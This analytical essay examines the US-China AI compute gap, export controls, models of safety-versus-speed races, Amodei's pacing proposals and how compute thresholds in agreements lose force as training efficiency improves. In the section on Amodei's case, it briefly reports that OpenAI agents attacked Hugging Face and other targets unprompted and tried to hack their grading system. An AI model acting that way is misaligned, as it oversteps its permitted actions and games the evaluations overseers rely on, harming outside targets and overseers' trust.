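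Other measures of the compute gap produce very different results. The most detailed study of a single site is *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), which uses satellite images of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye used the type, size and number of cooling units to work out how much heat the equipment could remove, and so how much power the computers inside could draw. They estimated 286 megawatts for the four buildings with enough cooling for AI chips. From estimates of Huawei's chip sales, they then estimated that the three buildings already running held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the weaker 910B.

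Together these equal about 81,000 H100s (90% range 36,000 to 141,000), or 7% of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Colossus 2 has about 40% as much computing power as ChinaTalk found for the whole of China. Only two of the other Chinese sites that Epoch AI reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. But if Huawei's chips perform as specified, Horinger could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than that.

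China looks weakest when compared on chip production. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. One cause is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

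Of the measures used to compare the two countries, electrical capacity makes China look strongest. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 56 gigawatts of data centres in the United States and over 24 in China. They note that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15.

| What is compared | American advantage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Power capacity of data centres | 2.3 to 1 | Everlyn and colleagues |
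| All usable AI chips, including smuggled and rented ones | 6 to 1 | ChinaTalk |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 to 1 | Cottier and Bye |
| Output of Nvidia and Huawei | 25 to 1 | Somala and Bye |

The power figure overstates China's position because many data centres hold no AI chips and Chinese chips do less work per watt. The production figure leaves out the chips Chinese firms buy, smuggle or rent. Usable chips are the best measure of which country can train and run the best models, but they are also among the hardest to count.

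### What tighter controls could add

Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, and forecasts the ratio under two policies. In the first, President Trump bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese firms rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. In the second, Washington enforces its rules on rental and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. The forecasts for 2030 also depend on how quickly China expands its own chip production.

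The last two columns show each ratio as a time lead, calculated with the usual formula and assuming that both sides get new methods at the same time.

| Policy and year | Compute ratio | Time lead if effective compute grows 6-fold a year | Time lead at 24-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, 2027 | 7 | 13 months | 7 months |
| Strict controls, 2027 | 12 | 17 months | 9 months |
| Bargaining, 2030, slow Chinese chip growth | 5 | 11 months | 6 months |
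| Bargaining, 2030, fast Chinese chip growth | 3 | 7 months | 4 months |
| Strict controls, 2030, slow Chinese chip growth | 17 | 19 months | 11 months |
| Strict controls, 2030, fast Chinese chip growth | 5 | 11 months | 6 months |

Anthropic's claim that tighter controls would give the United States 11 times China's compute is close to Rhodium's figure of 12 times for 2027. For 2030, however, Rhodium projects a ratio of 5 if controls are strict and Chinese chipmaking grows fast, the same as if Washington bargains and Chinese chipmaking grows slowly. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy between strict controls and bargaining, partly because Washington worries about Chinese retaliation.

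The faster training efficiency improves, the less time the United States gains from each chip it withholds. Doubling the ratio of US to Chinese compute adds ln 2 / ln *g* years to the US lead, where *g* is the annual growth factor of effective compute, whatever the ratio was before. The added lead is 4.6 months if effective compute grows 6-fold a year, 2.6 months at 24-fold, and 1.3 months at 576-fold, which is twice the 24-fold pace on a log scale. However, with faster growth, each month of lead also means a larger gap in ability.

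### The gap between models

Epoch AI found that every model at the top of its capability index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Chow (2026) recalls in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts in 2022 put the American lead at three years or more. Those experts were guessing, long before the index existed, so the lead may have shrunk less than these figures suggest.

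If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, a sixfold advantage in compute alone would give a lead of about seven months. This matches Epoch AI's average, but that may be a coincidence, because late access to methods also lengthens the gap and distillation shortens it.

In July 2026, Chow wrote in the *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba owns, that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" after new releases from Moonshot and Alibaba. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, attracted the most attention. In *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, Shen (2026) reported that analysts thought it could narrow the gap to weeks. Moonshot claimed that K3 performed about as well as Claude Fable, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

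A week after K3's release, the American and British governments published a less flattering result in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their benchmarks tests whether a model can build a working attack from a known software flaw. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, as Shen reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Both claims could be true, since a model can do well on general tests and poorly on a skill its developer has not trained as hard. A government that cares about cyberweapons should give more weight to the cyberattack result.

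Osmonbekov's September account relied on older models. It described Chinese and American models as neck and neck, citing Stanford's finding that Anthropic's best model led DeepSeek's by only 2.7%. Caixin Global (2026) had reported that figure in April, three months before K3 came out. The figure appears to be a gap in ratings based on users' votes. Users favor pleasant answers to everyday questions, so these ratings can miss large differences on hard tasks.

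Even with an agreed test, the gap in months depends on how it is measured. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that scores rise in jumps as developers release new models, so a follower's model rarely has the same score as one of the leader's. Suppose the leader releases a model that scores 150 on 1 January and another that scores 156 on 1 June, and the follower releases one that scores 154 on 1 July. The gap is one month if measured from the leader's June model and six months if measured from its January model. A straight line between the leader's two models reaches 154 around mid-April, which makes the gap a little under three months. The 37-day figure for K3 is the first kind of measurement, because it counts from the release of Fable 5, which K3 approached but did not clearly match.

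The gap in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. The top score on Epoch AI's index had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gap equals almost seven months. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by 8 points in early 2026, but that gap amounted to only about four months, which would make sense if the top score had started rising by about 24 points a year.

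### Where the nine months come from

In late November, reports instead pointed to a widening gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote that the American lead, previously three to six months, was stretching to nine. Both linked this to chip restrictions and a crackdown on distillation.

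These articles appeared eight and ten days after the new rule took effect. No developer could have trained and released a model under it by then, so the nine-month figure is a forecast. It and the July and September accounts can both be right, because those accounts describe models trained while Chinese firms could still rent chips and query American models more freely.

The forecast is plausible. If the gap starts at four months, the smallest that Epoch AI measured for Chinese models, and effective compute grows 24-fold a year, removing all of China's smuggled and rented chips would add about three months. If distillation has cut the compute Chinese labs need by a factor of five, ending it would add about six more, for a total of 13. A nine-month gap is therefore possible even if Washington and the American labs only partly succeed in stopping both. The gap would take time to widen because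 chips already in China would keep working.

Early signs suggested that the rule was having an effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. They also point out a gap in the rules, which allow Chinese companies to build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

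Chinese models have meanwhile kept improving. In December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). On a separate index, it trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points. These results do not contradict the nine-month forecast, since Moonshot must have done most of the work before the rule existed.

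### Did scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient?

Many people think the controls unintentionally helped China. The analyst Brendan Burke told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs found their more efficient attention methods because they had less compute, whereas American labs at first just used more chips.

DeepSeek-V3 is the usual example of export controls prompting efficiency gains, but it fits only in part. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, and the controls had slowed the links between these chips but not their arithmetic. The model's technical report describes special software to keep the links from delaying training, and the controls probably did prompt that invention.

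But companies that face no export controls have made similar gains. Magic, an American startup with a small budget, made a fiftyfold saving over DeepSeek's methods. Its result supports the idea that scarcity encourages efficiency, but a shortage of money can evidently have the same effect as a chip ban. Anthropic has kept most of its training runs modest despite having plenty of chips.

Scarcity also slows research, because developers need compute to find better methods. Under Greenblatt's formula for software progress, a lab with half the research compute improves its methods only 73% as fast. Its researchers would have to become about 76% more productive to make up for this, and the lab would still have only half as many chips to use the methods on. Scarcity may well have steered Chinese researchers towards saving compute, but it would have to have made them much more productive for the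 controls to have helped China overall.

Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that Chinese teams are expert at getting as much as possible from few chips, but that "what's still missing is a risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm". By contrast, Epoch AI argues that small labs can more easily pursue risky ideas. Yao's account seems closer to what has happened so far, since scaling laws and reasoning models came from American labs.

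### What Chinese labs would do with more chips

Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at the conference that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese labs and were putting huge amounts of it into next-generation research. Chinese labs were "stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand", Lin said, according to eWeek. With more chips, they would presumably do more of the research they now postpone. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI thought the gap might be widening, because American companies keep many of their best models private. Researchers at the conference put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years at under 20%, though Yao was more hopeful.

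Chinese executives have reasons to sound modest, since talk of parity invites tighter controls, but their customers' experience supports their modest claims. In November 2026 DeepSeek reportedly began limiting free users of its chatbot. It cut off long conversations, which take more computing power, and users noticed daily caps and a limit on how much text they could enter (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). If efficiency could replace chips, DeepSeek should have been among the last to need such limits.

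The episode is less informative about training. A company may limit free use because it has too few chips or because it wants to move chips to research or paying customers, and American companies limit free use too. The episode does show that DeepSeek had uses for more compute than it could get. The same is true of China as a whole. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand exceeded supply.

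However, if companies held off buying H200s at Beijing's request, American policy caused only part of the shortage.

In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that the controls had "meaningfully constrained" China's AI development, and that the important question was where the United States would be without them. Anthropic would gain from tighter controls, but this is the right question. Chhabra did not answer it, and no one else has a good answer, because we cannot observe how China would have done without the controls. The record supports a weaker claim, that Chinese labs wanted more compute, had productive uses for it, and trailed by several months with the compute they had.

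### A better test in 2027

Outsiders could learn more from the November rule than from the previous four years, because it targets a large and growing source of compute from a known date. If compute determines who leads, Chinese models released from about mid-2027 should fall further behind, by two to three months for each doubling of the compute ratio at 24-fold growth. If the ratio doubles and the gap stays the same, Chinese labs must be making up the difference through better methods or copying.

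American labs moved against distillation in the same month, so if the gap widens, it will be hard to tell how much of the change comes from lost chips and how much from lost access to American models. Comparing Chinese developers with each other might help. Alibaba designs its own AI chips and has sold an estimated 470,000 of them. The rental rule should therefore hurt it less than a startup that depends on rented Nvidia chips, while a crackdown on distillation would affect both.

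The size of the cut is also unknown. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves firms based in China, and none would say. Licence applications under the new rule could give the US government a much better count, at least of the larger customers.

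## How much safety work a leader can afford

Amodei defends chip controls partly as a way to gain time for safety work. In early 2025 he told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it might spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe, though he warned that this might not work. Most estimates now put the US lead at months, and faster efficiency gains shorten the lead that any given compute advantage provides. Several models of how competitors trade safety against speed help show what a shorter lead would do.

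### A lead as room for precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

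A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap of Δ. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level at least Δ below the leader's, so it would succeed with a probability of at most *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect a payoff of *s*(1 − *e*). It gains nothing by overtaking as long as

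*s* ≤ Δ / *e*

At maximum enmity, a leader with a gap of 0.3 can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity were half as strong, it could maintain 0.6. Halving the leader's gap also halves the safety level it can maintain.

The table gives the chance of disaster for *µ* = 1, meaning that the most capable team possible gains as much from its skill as a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

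| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity raises the risk here. So does adding teams, except when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With *µ* = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats four others.

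Knowing more about the teams' capabilities also makes the race more dangerous, which surprised Armstrong and his co-authors. A team has more reason to skimp on safety if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), however, found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that public information is usually safer than private information, because some states discover that they are far apart and compete less. The exception is a very decisive race, in which a small advantage in performance almost guarantees victory.

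Cheaper training could raise the risk of disaster in the 2013 model by bringing in more teams or by narrowing the gap between the top two. But the model has no budgets or prices, and each team chooses its safety level only once. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster and that precautions never help a team win. These assumptions fit a race for a single decisive breakthrough better than competition between products, where customers may avoid an unsafe system.

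### When cheaper compute makes developers safer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, added a price for compute. Each developer buys compute and splits it between performance (*X_p*) and safety (*X_s*):

performance: *p* = *B* · *X_p*^β

safety: *s* = *A* · *X_s*^α · *p*^(−θ)

Here *s* is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* measure how productive its safety and performance work is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. The last exponent, θ, measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. A developer's chance of winning rises with its performance relative to its rivals'.

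If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by *k*, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of *k*^(α − θβ). When developers are identical, cheaper compute therefore makes the race safer if θ is below α/β and more dangerous if θ is above it. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, a developer starts with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, and a lower price lets it buy six times as much compute for each purpose. Its chance rises to 93% if θ is 0.5 and falls to 85% if θ is 1.5.

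A better training algorithm can be worse for safety than a cheaper chip. A cheaper chip lowers the cost of both safety and performance work, but an algorithm that improves only performance raises *B* without making safety research cheaper. If θ is 1 and *B* doubles, the odds of avoiding disaster halve unless the developer shifts resources to safety.

Nobody has measured θ for today's AI agents. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 result that helpful and harmless language models improve similarly with size. This is mildly encouraging, but those models were chatbots that could do far less than today's agents.

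In the model, an overwhelming advantage is also safer than a modest one. If one developer gets compute so cheaply that its rivals can't compete, it can spend most of its resources on safety. A smaller discount can make things worse, because the developer spends much of the extra compute on performance. This result assumes that the prize stays the same size. A developer that wants advanced AI sooner for its own sake would have less reason to slow down once it was safely ahead.

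These results were computed at many chosen settings, not proved mathematically. They also assume that compute is the only input and that nobody enters or leaves the race.

### Followers that gamble

In both models, a big enough lead makes the leader careful. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) examined what the follower does in the meantime in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper about two rival states. Each state's knowledge of a technology can rise through three levels. In every period, a state either waits or deploys a version of the technology. More powerful versions raise the chance of winning but also the chance of a disaster. A state at the top level has mastered the technology and cannot cause a disaster.

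Winning is worth 0, losing costs *e*, and a disaster costs each state 1. Consider a follower that is sure to lose if it waits. If deploying now gives it a chance *w* of winning and a chance *d* of causing a disaster, it should gamble when

*e* · *w* > (1 − *e*) · *d*

A follower with a 20% chance of winning and a 15% chance of disaster would gamble if its enmity were 0.6 but wait if it were 0.3. The full model is more complicated because a waiting state may also learn enough to catch up.

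A clear lead is safer when enmity is moderate or the follower is far behind. But when enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, the chance of disaster can fall if the follower catches up, because it no longer has to take risks to compete. The United States and China may well be in this second situation, with the follower only months behind. If so, a leader that used its whole lead for safety work would still face danger from its rival.

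Safety research can also increase the overall risk in this model. If the most powerful version of a technology becomes somewhat safer, a state may deploy it instead of a weaker version the state understands better. Further safety improvements reduce the overall risk only once the technology is fairly safe.

Stafford and his co-authors assume that a disaster is always worse than losing the race and that both states learn at the same rate. Where the model allows several outcomes, they study the one with the least risk, so real rivals could run a higher risk than the model predicts.

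### Matching a rival with 29% of the compute

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, tries to estimate how much safety the United States can afford today, which none of these models does. Parrack takes the safety case for pacing as given and asks how much it would weaken national security. In Parrack's version, labs might cap the compute they use for research but would keep putting AI to use.

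Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research speed grows less than proportionally with compute, so the lab's 3.5-fold advantage makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast, roughly what a square-root relationship would give.

If the two labs are equally efficient, the American one can match its rival's pace with 1/3.5, or about 29%, of its research compute. It could give the other 71% to safety and security. The 29% doesn't depend on how well research scales with compute, because two equally efficient labs with the same compute work at the same speed. It does depend on the size of the edge:

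| Leader's edge in compute | Research speed at full effort, compared with the rival's | Share of compute needed to match the rival | Share left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.2 times | 67% | 33% |
| 2-fold | 1.4 times | 50% | 50% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.9 times | 29% | 71% |

The first two rows correspond to the AI Futures Project's forecast, in which a leading American company faces a Chinese national project that pools most of China's chips. Even then, the company could set aside a third to a half of its compute for safety work and still move at least as fast as its rival.

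Parrack also expects the United States to keep an advantage in deployment. If China used half its compute for research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left to run AI systems. That estimate is generous to the United States because several American labs do similar research separately. If three of them each used as much compute for research as all of China, the advantage would still be 15-fold.

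The nine-to-one figure is towards the high end of recent estimates. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November, Dan Wang puts the advantage at about seven to one and American labs' lead at six to nine months.

A leading lab that matches its rival's research speed may not keep its whole lead. If it also cuts its training runs to 29% of their former size, it loses the part of its lead that came from larger runs. If the rival can copy its methods, the rival improves through both labs' research, so equal research speed would not be enough to stay ahead.

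### Giving up compute or giving up time

When efficiency improves faster, the same compute ratio gives a shorter lead in months. How this affects safety depends on whether safety work needs compute or time. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests requiring labs to give at least 25% of their compute to safety research. The table compares how much of its lead a lab that previously gave none would lose by meeting this requirement with how much it would lose by pausing for three months. It uses the 3.5-fold edge and the usual formula for the time lead, and assumes that both sides get new methods at the same time.

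| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time lead | Share of the lead used by a three-month pause | Lead lost by moving 25% of compute to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 8.4 months | 36% | 1.9 months |
| 24-fold | 4.7 months | 63% | 1.1 months |
| 576-fold | 2.4 months | more than all of it | 0.5 months |

Giving a quarter of compute to safety work shortens the lead by about 23% in every row, while the pause takes up a growing share of it. The lab's research would also slow by about 14%, but with a 3.5-fold edge it would still be faster than its rival's. A leader in a fast race can therefore spare plenty of compute for safety work but very little time.

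That exchange is possible for only some safety work. Running more tests or more AI safety researchers takes compute, but outside reviews, new laws, and observing how a model behaves after months of use take time. If AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else, a shorter lead could still leave time for the same amount of safety work. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, doubts that this will be enough and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI helping on the research.

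### Amodei's case for pacing

In September 2026 Amodei argued that AI companies should slow down, for two reasons. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to, and had tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In Jensen's model, this is a worry that θ is high, since the same flaw does more harm in a more capable system.

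Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models can, so extra time would be useful. The essay proposes three steps:

- Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on how fast AI advances.
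- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two this way and says coordination would let American firms do so without giving up their country's lead. A lead of six to nine months can't provide that much time by itself. Either American labs would have to at least keep pace with China's even after slowing down, or China would have to slow down too.

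Lifland makes a similar criticism. Lifland would prefer that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to reach an agreement with China. If that failed, Lifland would want American labs to resume as slowly as they could without losing the race.

### Would China catch up?

Within a week of Amodei's essay, two columnists objected that slowing down would help China. Leavy (2026) made the objection in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, relied on an argument by Chris Brose, president of Anduril, a defence firm that builds AI-driven systems. During the Cold War, a country that fell behind in missiles could catch up by building more, but Brose thinks a country behind in self-improving AI might never catch up.

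Amodei used to accept much of this. In the ChinaTalk interview, he said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if American laws slowed American companies. He now relies on a large compute advantage, tight chip controls and coordination to prevent that.

If Brose is right, the current leader benefits, and with far more chips it could slow down somewhat and stay ahead. The objection is much stronger against a complete stop than against the pacing Parrack describes. It is also stronger if the two sides' AI is nearly equal, because a short delay could then change who reaches self-improvement first.

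A lab that sprints can also lose time to setbacks. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A lab that loses two months a year to setbacks gets no further than one that works steadily at 83% of full speed. This supports pacing only if haste caused the setbacks, which is plausible for safety failures but less clear for failed runs. Abiri argues more generally that good rules need not slow innovation, though much of the research concerns environmental rules rather than AI.

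China might also slow down if America does. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, data and talent from what they get through American models, smuggled chips and espionage. Suppose the American lead is six months of progress at the current pace, and American labs cut their pace in half. If China kept its pace, it would catch up in 12 months. If half of China's progress came from American advances, and that half also slowed by half, catching up would take 24 months.

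No one knows the true share. *America First*, an essay from August 2026, bases a similar argument on a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech and acknowledges that the argument is speculative. Some of the help would also continue if American labs slowed down. Smuggled chips would keep working, and Chinese firms could keep learning from existing American models until they caught up with them. Parrack therefore wants labs to use the extra time to improve their security, because a rival that steals a finished model can erase a lead immediately.

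Some versions of pacing would slow American research well below China's speed. Lifland and colleagues suggest that labs use 25% of their compute for safety and at least 70% to serve outside users, which would leave at most 5% for research that makes models more capable. If a Chinese lab with 1/3.5 of an American lab's compute used half of it for such research, it would be using almost three times as much as the American lab. The American lab's research would be only about 60% as fast as the Chinese lab's, unless China slowed too.

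Planning to keep China permanently behind also carries a danger. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects Beijing to reject any deal that would keep it behind, and thinks the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a mutual deal. Bauschard asks how China would respond if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. One possible answer, based on Stafford's model, is that a capable follower may take more risks.

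### What leaders have done with their leads

So far, leading companies seem to have used most of their advantage to go faster. In the one week of July 2026 for which Anthropic published figures, it used about 6% of its research and development compute for safety. By Parrack's figures, a leading lab could give up 71% of that compute and still match a Chinese rival's research speed. The comparison is rough, because a single week may be unusual and some safety work needs people more than chips, but these problems can't easily explain such a wide gap. METR also found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in October as a year earlier.

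Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a mixed record, in which Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. OpenAI lost time through its pauses and cancelled release, but these followed safety failures and were not a planned use of its lead.

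Competition between American firms explains much of this. The United States may be months ahead of China, but a single company may be only weeks ahead of its nearest American rival. The relevant gap in Armstrong's model is between the first and second teams, whatever their nationality. A company that slowed down alone could lose customers and staff to another American lab long before China caught up. Amodei's second step is meant to solve this problem, but he says some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

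Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doesn't trust the industry to police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when it proposed a slowdown. An agreed pace could protect its position. Its rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX welcomed the proposal, which suggests that they did not see it only as a way to hold them back.

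Anthropic's strategy assumes that having a safety-minded company in front helps. Amodei says that a leading company can pull others towards better practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Jensen and colleagues offer only limited support for this idea. In their model, helping a developer can make the race safer if it takes safety much more seriously than its rivals, but often makes the race more dangerous if it is only somewhat more careful.

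Amodei says Anthropic has since taken voluntary first steps towards the speed limits and other rules it wants Congress to pass. Further figures on how Anthropic divides its compute would show whether safety's share is growing. If the share stayed near 6%, a longer American lead would probably bring little extra safety unless a law or an agreement between companies required it.

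## What falling compute needs do to agreements and limits

A law or agreement that limits AI needs something outsiders can count, and most proposals count compute. New methods are hard to count because they spread as code or in people's heads, but a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 33,000 H100s working for three months. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they draw about 46 megawatts. Few organisations can afford a site that size, and satellites can photograph the cooling equipment it needs, as they did at Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia.

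*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 and recommends a treaty with a compute threshold above which developers would have to meet extra requirements. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) found that the rules then in preparation in the United States, the EU, the UK and China mostly relied on a similar idea, that larger pretraining runs lead to more capable models. But companies were already making models more capable through reasoning, which uses extra compute when a model answers a question, and a limit on pretraining does not cover that extra compute.

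### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today and methods become *a* times as efficient each year. After *t* years, a model of the same ability takes

10²⁶ / *a^t* operations

The table uses a sixfold yearly gain, the estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

| Years from now | Operations for the same ability | H100s needed to finish in three months | Power |
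|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 33,000 | 46 megawatts |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,500 | 8 megawatts |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 920 | 1.3 megawatts |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 | 0.2 megawatts |

By the third year, the site uses about as much power as a supermarket, and no satellite would pick it out.

If methods improve sixfold a year, a hidden cluster a hundredth the size of the monitored ones can match what they do today after ln 100 / ln 6, or about 2.6 years. If methods improve only 1.9-fold a year, the slowest of the published estimates, it needs about seven years. It will take longer if the project learns new methods late or if they work less well in small runs.

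As training needs less compute, a hidden cluster can eventually match today's best models. Monitored sites will still be ahead if they have kept improving their models, but if a treaty has frozen their progress, the hidden cluster's models will be as good as any in the world. Falling compute needs therefore do the most damage to a long pause.

For this reason, one draft treaty sets its limits far lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. It caps training runs at 10²⁴ operations and sets the monitoring threshold for clusters at the equivalent of 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth of chips. At 40% of capacity, 16 H100s would need about 520 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. After three and a half years of sixfold annual efficiency gains, the same chips could train a model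 as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today in a single year. Even a limit this strict can't last for decades unless methods improve much more slowly, so the draft also restricts research.

### Anthropic's case for 10²⁵

Compute thresholds have already begun to miss frontier models. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of its models that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold at that level could miss some highly capable models. According to IT之家, McCandlish said the Hugging Face incident had already fallen outside the rules because they relied on that threshold alone. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's AI safety law. Since June 2026, it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers.

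McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That counts in the proposal's favour, although a rich company can also afford to comply with new rules more easily than a smaller rival can.

If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, cutting the threshold tenfold would offset about 15 months of progress. The lower threshold would still miss some important models. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the proposed threshold.

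Lowering the threshold further brings in many more developers. At $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $150 million, 10²⁵ about $15 million and 10²⁴ about $1.5 million. Dozens of startups and some universities could afford 10²⁴. Each would have to report its runs and test its models, and if the number of inspectors stayed fixed, they would have to check each report less thoroughly. Applying the rule only to large developers, as Anthropic proposes, avoids most of this burden but exempts small companies like Magic, even though its $4 million model is strong.

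### Lowering the line automatically

A rule could lower its threshold every year to keep covering models of the same ability. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would fall to 10²³ in just under four years. A training run of that size costs about $150,000, so the rule would by then cover a large share of ordinary AI research.

Regulators would also have to choose the rate in advance, and estimates of annual efficiency gains differ too much for that. A schedule that assumed sixfold annual gains would cut the threshold 216-fold in three years. If methods had improved only 1.9-fold a year, a sevenfold cut would have been enough, and the rule would cover models far weaker than intended. Regulators could instead review the threshold every six months or so, but they would need recent compute figures from developers, who mostly keep them secret.

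### Slowing the methods instead

Limits on research compute address the cause of the decay. Suppose an agreement cut research compute at every monitored lab to a tenth and left staff numbers unchanged. Under Greenblatt's formula, methods would improve at about 35% of their old pace, so a sixfold yearly gain would fall to 1.9-fold. The wait for the hidden cluster would grow from 2.6 years to about seven.

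Such a limit is harder to check than a limit on the size of a run. Labs use the same chips for experiments and for serving customers, so inspectors would have to tell the two uses apart inside a working data centre. A lab could also switch chips back to experiments. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that this would cause a sudden jump in progress.

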